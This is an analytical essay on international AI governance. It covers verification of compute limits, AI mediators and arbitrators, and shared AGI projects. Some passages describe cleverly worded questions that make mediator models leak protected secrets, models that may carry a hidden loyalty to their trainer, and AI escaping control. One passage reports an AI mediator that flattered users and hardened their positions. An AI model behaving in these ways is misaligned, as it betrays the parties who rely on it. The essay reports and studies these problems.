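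The inspectorate would have a harder job than its predecessors. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Recruiting experts could also be hard, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier laboratory may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Mauricio Baker's more hopeful view that, with preparation, the difficulties would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully.

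### Data centres that nobody declared

Network taps record only what happens in data centres that the inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that enforcement would fail first at undeclared sites. They are optimistic that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the memory they need. Older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still miss about a million.

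Small sites are also hard to spot. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the rule it would break. Several proposals limit the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The draft treaty led by the United States and China would set the limit at 10²⁴, another proposal at 10²⁵ and two others at 10²⁷. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a hidden site would reach the limits in about these times:

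| Hidden H100s | Visible from outside | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hotel's or hospital's | 1 month | 9½ months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

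To enforce the strictest limit, inspectors would have to find 1,000-chip sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings. The loosest limit is far easier to enforce, because breaking it within a year takes nearly 100,000 chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a limit has to fall over time to stay effective, which makes it harder to enforce.

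These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply, so a state might power a large site without using the public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that underwater data centres would be hard to find, but that a network of many small sites would involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Leaks could become less likely if AI took over the accomplices' work.

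### Leaks, kill switches and users

The Verifier could learn sensitive information from a Prover. The taps may sit where the data centre has already decrypted its traffic, so a spy would want access to them. The audit room is even more sensitive because the Verifier's machines there process model weights and customers' messages, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest machine could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

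Armed forces face a further problem because the locations of their computers are secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container. Its owner would then move the container to an undisclosed place while the data centre kept reporting. They call the idea speculative and note that the Verifier could defeat it by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and locating the container from when its sensors registered the disturbance.

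Others worry that a monitoring system could become a means of control, and some proposals give them reason to. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches for AI chips. They also discuss gathering a country's chips into monitored facilities, where an operator could cut power to a whole facility from a single point. Whoever controlled those switches would have the chokepoint effect over that country's AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could use verification to do harm. The Oxford scheme and Cankaya's are safer in this respect because they mainly produce evidence and leave the response to governments. If a treaty included a switch, threshold control could prevent either side from using it alone.

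Neither safeguard would protect the people who use AI. Under Cankaya's design, the Prover must keep, or be able to reproduce, a record of users' conversations, and the Verifier can later have it screened with new software and against new rules. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies act together as a single Prover. This is sensible when planning for a hostile rival, but it leaves nobody in the procedure to represent users. The system could be neutral between Washington and Beijing and still give each government a searchable record of what its own citizens had asked. Rules about training would need far fewer of these records than rules about use. For domestic regulation, Harack and colleagues suggest that civil society groups could help verify the facility where the checks take place.

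### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

No government had agreed to install any of these systems by the end of 2026. Talks on AI safety were among the most important results of the May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he claimed a lead of at least a year and said he was "not looking to open it up". A leader who believes he has such a lead has little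 reason to accept inspectors, even if he wants some warning of accidents.

By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share.

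Several governments and companies made broader promises on 9 November in the Paris Call for AI safety, which President Macron of France organised. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts test their systems and to build in ways to interrupt them. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common public repository and to improve warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, but neither the United States nor China signed, The Next Web reported. The promised tests and reports would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

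Competition over chips intensified at the same time. On 15 November the United States announced a pact with nine partners to protect AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed groupings. The next day the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories, as well as the few factories elsewhere, to track the world's new chips.

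Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Chinese state media, which reported a more general statement by Xi that AI should remain "under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult. Of the agreements Harack and colleagues rated, rules about AI weapons were the hardest to verify, and they expected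 only limited checks to be possible even after five years of serious effort.

Researchers and companies have done more to prepare than governments have. In July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo works on such tools, so it would benefit from the support. On 24 November a group that included American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Some of this work could begin before either government accepts any limit. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their network device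 would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and engineers from both countries could then try to defeat it.

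## Could AI systems act as neutral mediators?

When checking compliance with a treaty rule takes human judgment, somebody has to read the other side's confidential data. A language model could read the data instead, report a short answer and delete the rest. The same method might help in lawsuits, mergers and quarrels between neighbours, where people would often reach a better deal if they could be frank without revealing private information to the other side.

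### What Forethought proposes

Forethought's 2026 essay *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools for reaching and keeping agreements, starting with the easiest to build. In fast facilitation, an AI system talks privately with each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, works out where they agree, and drafts a proposal. Members either approve it or complain, in which case the system redrafts it.

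In automated negotiation, each side has its own AI delegate, which learns what its client wants and tries to get it. The delegates talk through a separate mediator that receives each side's private information, favours nobody and looks for a deal that every side would accept.

Under automated arbitration, a contract clause would send any dispute to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator would collect records, interview both sides, give its reasons and release money from escrow. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and could finally go to court. Forethought expects cheap arbitration to make new deals possible, because the risk of an expensive dispute now stops people from signing contracts.

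Forethought also sketches "charter tech", programs that would read a draft constitution or company charter, predict how people might exploit it and suggest safer wording. Only wide access would make this safe, since an aspiring autocrat could use the same analysis to find loopholes.

Forethought concedes that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs, or the neutrality that full arbitration needs.

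### A mediator that keeps nothing

A human mediator remembers the secrets each side shares. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model that cannot remember them. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the form of the inputs and the answers it may give. For example, if two people want to know which of them is richer, each enters a figure, and the model may reply only "first" or "second". The model keeps no record of the conversation, so it cannot later leak the figures or use them against anyone.

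In the 1980s, cryptographers found a way for two people to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other or to a trusted third party, but such methods need a precise mathematical question. An AI model could handle vaguer questions, such as whether two research groups' unpublished projects overlap, or whether a company stores passwords unsafely. The guarantee would be weaker, because nobody can prove that a model will answer correctly.

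Even a one-word answer reveals some information. Someone who could repeat the wealth comparison with 20 invented figures, halving the range each time, could identify the other person's wealth from a million possibilities. A mediator with no memory would not detect the repetition, so something outside it has to count the questions.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version. They ran small open models inside secure hardware, which hides the computation from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running. The hardware cannot stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer. In one test, a party submitted a document and others asked questions about it. Cleverly written questions made two of the three models reveal protected details every time, and the third 57% of the time.

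Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Leaks fell to 5% or less. That rate would be acceptable in a dispute over an invoice but is too high for a valuable trade secret, because at 5% an attacker who asked 14 separate questions would probably get a leak. Duddu and He also assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Two American companies might accept this, but China would not, which is partly why the designs for treaty inspection exist.

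Secrecy also protects conspirators, and Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coups among the dangers. Coup plotters are now deterred by not knowing who would join them. A mediator could ask every officer in private whether he would join if enough others did, and announce the result only if enough agreed. Officers who wanted to refuse an illegal order together could use it too. Forethought expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, but treats the question as open.

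### What bargainers lose by bluffing

Even a perfectly secure mediator has to deal with people who lie to it. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over a small company that is worth v million dollars to the buyer and c million to the seller. Each side knows only its own value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each sends the mediator a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise there is no deal.

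If both were honest, every worthwhile deal would go through. But a buyer who offers a little less than v pays less whenever the deal still happens, and loses only deals that were barely worth making. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than c. In the standard equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, they offer:

- buyer: 2v/3 + 1/12
- seller: 2c/3 + 1/4

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if v − c is at least 1/4, so they miss every deal worth less than $250,000 to them jointly. In thousands of dollars:

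| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300 | 683 | 450 | Trade at 567 |
| 700 | 400 | 550 | 517 | Trade at 533 |
| 600 | 400 | 483 | 517 | No deal, and a gain of 200 lost |

The total loss depends on the gap d = v − c. Positive gaps have density 1 − d, so the average possible gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The gain they actually get is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. That is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals happen, but the ones that fail are the least valuable.

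A cleverer rule would not recover the rest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can have all four of these properties, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out:

- every worthwhile trade happens
- neither side gains by lying
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- the rule needs no outside money

The theorem assumes that the two private figures are independent and that their possible ranges overlap. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) adds the technical condition that no part of either range is ruled out. In this example, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that 84% is the most any rule can achieve.

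Outside money would solve the problem. If the buyer paid the seller's cost and the seller received the buyer's value, neither could gain by lying, but someone else would have to cover the difference. In the table's failed deal, that would be $200,000, the entire gain from the trade. A large market offers a cheaper solution. With many buyers and sellers, a rule that the economist Preston McAfee published in 1992 makes honesty each trader's best strategy and gives up at most one trade, the least valuable. Sharing one exchange therefore has an advantage over hiring a private mediator for each deal.

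The theorem holds however intelligent the mediator is. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest AI bargainers left some gains from trade unrealised. The theorem assumes that everyone acts strategically, so people who dislike lying may do better than it predicts. AI delegates trained to get the best result for their clients would probably act more strategically.

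### Checking the figures

The theorem applies only when the mediator must rely on what the parties tell it. If a mediator could read the seller's accounts and the buyer's forecasts, and confirm that the company is worth $400,000 to the seller and $600,000 to the buyer, it could set the price at $500,000. Lying would achieve nothing, and every worthwhile deal would go through. A human accountant could do the same, but the parties would have to trust the accountant with their books.

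*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies similar reasoning to inventions. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, and once she has described it, the buyer may not need to pay. The paper proposes that two AI agents, one for each side, discuss the idea inside secure hardware. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, an inventor who could get a fraction α of the idea's value without a deal would get (1 + α)/2 with one, so 20% would become 60%. Her payment grows with the value she reveals, so she does best to reveal everything. This result holds only if the agents are perfectly loyal and the invention is worth no more than the hardware can protect.

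A mediator can use documents to check what a factory costs to run, but not how badly someone wants an apology. People can forge records or leave some out, and those with the most to hide may refuse to take part. In the example, a buyer who values the company at the full $1 million expects to gain about $281,000 from sealed offers but only $250,000 if the mediator verifies both figures and splits the difference. Any buyer who values the company above about $854,000 would rather keep the figure private. Refusing verification would hint that the buyer's figure is high, so a seller might insist on it.

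### Two experiments with AI mediators

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller accused of sending a buyer the wrong basketball jersey. The sellers argued with the buyer, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews the two had posted about each other. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator and some had none.

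The buyer or seller walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Sellers did become calmer after the AI spoke, with a score for negative emotion in their messages falling from 0.24 to 0.18, while the human mediators made no reliable difference. The AI also suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to do so, compared with 7% for the humans. There was weaker evidence that it helped the two sides find more valuable deals when their priorities differed.

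The human mediators were online workers with a page of instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals. The AI mediator could see each side's stated priorities, and Hale and Gratch paid sellers according to those priorities, so sellers had little reason to mislead it. This removed the central difficulty in the bargaining problem, which is the incentive to mislead. The experiment also could not show whether a seller should have trusted the mediator, since the same company had made both the mediator and the opponent.

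Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI system with professional mediators, but only in the private talk that comes before a negotiation. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional. The AI's estimates of what each student cared about had 36% less error than the professionals', and trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups.

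However, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. On a five-point scale, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important afterwards, while the other group's ratings fell by 0.36. Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that the AI was hardening people's positions. When they told it to challenge users more, its rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. Nobody negotiated afterwards, so the study can't show which kind of preparation leads to better agreements. A mediator that flattered each side equally in private would show no favouritism but could still make a settlement harder.

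Researchers can run many more disputes if language models play all the participants. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) takes this approach and uses legal experts to check the results. Simulated people may not get angry, lie or give in the way real people do.

### When the AI gives the verdict

Bias matters more in arbitration than in mediation because the parties can reject a mediator's suggestion but not an arbitrator's decision. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested many models on court cases and found significant bias in every one, across many characteristics of the people involved. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got lighter sentences, as studies of human courts have also found. Details that Chinese court documents rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, also influenced some models, so the bias probably did not come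 from court records alone.

Different models also have different biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the whole judgment, but more inclined to see victims as virtuous. The size of these effects varied between models. A party that knew these differences could therefore gain an advantage by getting its preferred model written into the contract.

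AI judges can even be swayed by which side they see first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. The weakest model changed 32% of its verdicts and the stronger ones about 12 to 15%. These were not legal disputes, but an AI arbitrator could easily check for the same flaw by judging every case in both orders, and could send the case to a human whenever the verdicts differed.

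Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judges, the paper's formula gives only 82%. If most arbitration services ran on two or three companies' models, a bias in one of them would affect thousands of cases in the same way.

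Forethought suggests a sensible next experiment, in which an AI arbitrator hears real cases alongside a human arbitrator whose decision is binding. People could then compare their decisions before any money depended on the AI's.

### Who trained the mediator?

*LLMs as trusted mediators*, a forum essay, imagines Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories using a model in secure hardware to explore a safety agreement. The essay argues that "no one needs to trust any person or organisation", only the hardware and the code. But the laboratories would also have to trust whoever trained the model, and they make the most capable models themselves. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse Claude as its mediator, and Anthropic to refuse GPT. Secure hardware can prove that the agreed model is running, but not that the model has no secret loyalty.

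The parties would more easily accept an open-weight model from a developer with no stake in the deal. Shumailov and colleagues note that full checks by secure hardware practically require open models, because outsiders need to know what they are checking. But they point out that anyone with a copy can search it for weaknesses in private. A party could try thousands of versions of its opening statement on its own copy and submit the one that worked best. The parties could reduce this risk by choosing at random, at the last moment, among several models that all of them had already accepted.

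### The systems around AI agents

Mediators and delegates also need ways to identify one another, make binding promises and undo mistakes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *agent infrastructure* for "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents affect the world around them. The paper compares it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers.

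The infrastructure has three functions. *Attribution* links an agent to a responsible person or company and to reliable information about the agent, such as a certificate that it deletes confidential data. *Shaping interactions* covers common languages for agents, points where a person can step in, and tools such as escrow contracts that hold agents to their promises. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project, funded by a British public research agency, that studies whether agents that distrust each other can design and follow such contracts themselves. *Detecting and remedying harm* includes incident reports and ways to reverse an agent's actions, as banks cancel fraudulent payments.

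Each function gives power to whoever runs it. A body that records who owns each agent could watch its users, and one that can revoke an agent's certificate could shut its owner out of business. A body that can reverse transactions in effect decides disputes over them, as a judge would.

Private operators have a mixed record. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A dominant operator also has reasons to keep its users from leaving. A restaurant, for example, can't move its Yelp reviews to Google. An advertising company might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts.

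Early choices may last even if they are bad. The system that directs traffic between the internet's networks lets any network advertise a route to any other, even a false one. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version exists, but it has spread slowly because it helps little until many networks adopt it.

Chan and colleagues suggest a specialised institution like the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers from many companies agree on the internet's technical standards in public. This seems a good model for the common languages, since no member can easily write the rules in its own favour. But the task force doesn't hold anyone's identity records or decide disputes. Other bodies would have to do these two jobs, and it would be safer to keep the jobs separate, so that the body that knows who owns an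 agent couldn't also cancel its contracts.

### Who tests the mediator?

Users can't detect an AI mediator's biases from a single case, so they need someone to test it on many. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator independent only if it can reach and publish its own conclusions, run and repeat its own tests, and continue its work over time.

Uhura, one of the African projects in the study, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. There is no sign that this slanted the results, but researchers who depend on a company for their next test have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, had more freedom because a foundation paid for its computing, about 20 hours of chip time for one study. The study did not cover auditors whom the laboratories hire directly, as under the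 White House accord, but they depend on the laboratories even more clearly.

All twelve projects depended on funding or credits that would run out. This is a serious weakness for testing a mediator, because its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year and each replacement could have new biases, so testing has to continue.

In the joint tests by government institutes, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A mediator with the same weakness would serve a Kenyan farmer worse than an English-speaking company in the same dispute, and an evaluator that used similar software to score the mediator might miss the difference. Adan and colleagues recommend that developers and cloud companies give evaluators renewable access for several years, including to a model's internal workings where a test requires it. Evaluators would also need a guarantee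 that an unwelcome result could not end that access.

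## Should rival parties build the most powerful AI in one shared project?

A company that trains an AI mediator could bias it in the company's favour, so rivals have reason to refuse it. They might accept a model that they had all paid for and controlled together. The banks that founded SWIFT reasoned similarly when they chose to own a network jointly instead of depending on Citibank's. Joint ownership could make the developer neutral between its owners, but it would owe nothing to anyone else, so it matters a great deal who the owners are.

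The proposals mostly concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan copies Intelsat, a treaty organisation through which governments built a shared satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. Nine democracies would found the AI version: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. These governments would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI, pay for much larger training runs than companies would attempt alone, and ban frontier training outside the project.

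The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

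The second condition matters more than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 78, exactly two-thirds. Only the founders' rule would then stop it from passing major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that rule out.

Countries that gave up frontier training would get cheap but limited access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The project would therefore rely on the chokepoint effect to protect its monopoly, and a government cut off from that trade would be unlikely to consider the project neutral.

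The plan's author calls its details "almost certainly off-base" and supports the idea only tentatively. The main worries are that nobody has tried anything like it, that a bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that a shared project could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a shared project that excludes both the United States and China. "Bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone, would build models together. Otherwise, the paper argues, these countries must either depend on foreign AI that its owners can withdraw, or do without it and fall behind.

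Members would contribute money, machines, data or people, and would probably receive licences to the models in return. A few core laboratories would do most of the work, and their managers could act quickly under the members' oversight. The blueprint lets the founders decide the voting and licensing rules, so it is hard to say how neutral the partnership would be between large and small members.

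Its case for feasibility is optimistic. It notes that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who have long worked in the United States, such as a German who has spent twenty years in California. It projects that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, bases his assessment on what the project would need to stay at the frontier while Washington tried to stop it. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reed (2026) in an interview that this would take about $500 billion over four years and some three million advanced chips. The partnership would have to buy those chips from American companies and would need American coding agents to get started.

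On 2 December 2026 seven European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, which will pool public computing power and private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). A consortium of states would own its non-profit laboratory. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The seven governments are also considering giving it 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running around the clock, or less than half a percent of Leicht's three million.

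The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, and will study models of the physical world and new training methods. This follows a suggestion in *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that middle powers bet on neglected approaches instead of matching American spending. The founders have not decided who may reuse the laboratory's models, and that decision will largely determine which parties it is neutral between.

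### Shares for anyone who can buy them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI in ordinary companies that are open to investors worldwide. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could buy shares in one leading company or several. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to arrange than a treaty and would rest on property law, which courts already know how to enforce.

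Bostrom compares it with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the national project at 0.96 and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

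Millions of people could also share in the company's profits while a handful controlled it. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders might hold the class with the most votes. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders who now control these companies have little reason to agree.

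Wide ownership is also meant to protect the company from its host government, because rich and well-connected investors would resist a seizure. In a partial test of this idea in 2026, Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic did not stop the Commerce Department from sending the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline, although the department backed down within three weeks.

### A project that only trains the base model

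AI developers start with *pre-training*, a long and expensive stage that produces a general base model, and then adapt that model to particular jobs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests limiting a central project to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In a fuller version of the idea, more than five companies would adapt the base model and compete to sell their versions. The project could not sell services, lobby politicians or advertise.

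The usual way to keep an intermediary neutral is to bar it from competing with its customers, and a shared AI project could follow this rule by selling nothing to the public. Even as a monopoly, it could not then charge the public monopoly prices or use its products to sway an election. But the project would still need to adapt models for its own use, including agents that do AI research, so its staff would have the most valuable capability before any of the companies did. The rule also leaves open who would own the project and appoint its managers, so the project could serve nine governments or one president.

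| Arrangement | Owners | Who decides | Who gets the model | Who could most easily seize it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and investors | The United States, except on major questions | Members and compliant countries, on the project's terms | The United States |
| Oxford partnership | Member states | Left to the founders | Members, probably by licence | Members that host the laboratories |
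| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Holders of the strongest shares, within the host's law | Customers the host allows | The host government |
| Base-model project | Left open | Left open | More than five companies | Its managers or the government above them |
| National project | One government | Its leaders | Whoever the leaders choose | Its leaders already control it |
| Regulated companies | Each company's investors | Each company, within the law | Paying customers | The government, one company at a time |

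### Fewer racers, fewer witnesses

The main argument for a single project is that it could pause for longer without losing its lead. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. If it finds a serious fault in its AI, it can pause for three months without losing its lead. If the American companies had merged, they could pause for nine. Forethought and Bostrom both think the ability to pause is most valuable when AI begins to improve itself, because a few months of safety work could matter enormously then.

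A single project would also mean fewer attempts at something dangerous. If each of four developers had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 19%. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

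However, the merger might shrink the nine-month lead. China could respond by combining its own laboratories and trying harder to steal the model. If the Americans lost five months of their lead, the merged project could pause for four, which is hardly better than before. Forethought also thinks it would be politically difficult to stop a project at all if it was justified by the need to beat China.

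Competition also does some good. Rival laboratories have the expertise to find hidden biases or false safety claims in one another's models, and they gain by publishing what they find. They also sell access to keep up with each other, which gives more people access to capable AI. A monopoly lacks these incentives. Its owners could write rules requiring transparency and wide access, but they could later change them, whereas a company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products.

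The governments that share an international project might monitor it in place of rival laboratories. Forethought argues that each government would fear the others and would therefore insist on checks. This is the best argument for having several owners rather than one. But the governments would have weaker AI than the project, and any auditor in that position could easily miss what the developer hid. Rival laboratories would be less likely to miss it because they have strong AI of their own.

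A shared project that included every major power could become more powerful than any single country in it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses such a project as a way to end a ban on dangerous AI development. Also, if the ban could end only once a certain state joined, that state could keep the ban in force by staying out.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AI development would probably do harm, because it would concentrate power. But it stresses how uncertain this is, and thinks it matters more whether either arrangement is done well or badly. Regulation could give competing companies some of the benefits of merging. Governments could require approval before anyone trained a much more capable model, or make the leading company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used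 for its best model. Regulators already treat some of this as their job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports reporting and independent testing for training runs larger than any before, which at the time meant more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A single national project looks worst as a check on power because it would have no competing laboratories or foreign partners, and secrecy could exclude most of the officials who might object. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. A national project might also be insecure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses whether to launch such a project, found that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise.

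A merger is not inevitable either. Rising costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two developers could split the market and both make a profit.

### When the host has a decisive lead

A shared project needs a host country, and for now that would most likely be the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The host has a reason to honour the agreement while it needs its partners' money, engineers and chip-making machines, but it may stop needing them if the project succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if AI progress becomes explosive, the first project to build AGI will reach a point where it determines what happens next for the world. The project could then choose whether to share its power with others.

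A large lead would let the project slow down safely, but it would also tempt the host to take over the project. The proposals therefore include ways to make a takeover fail.

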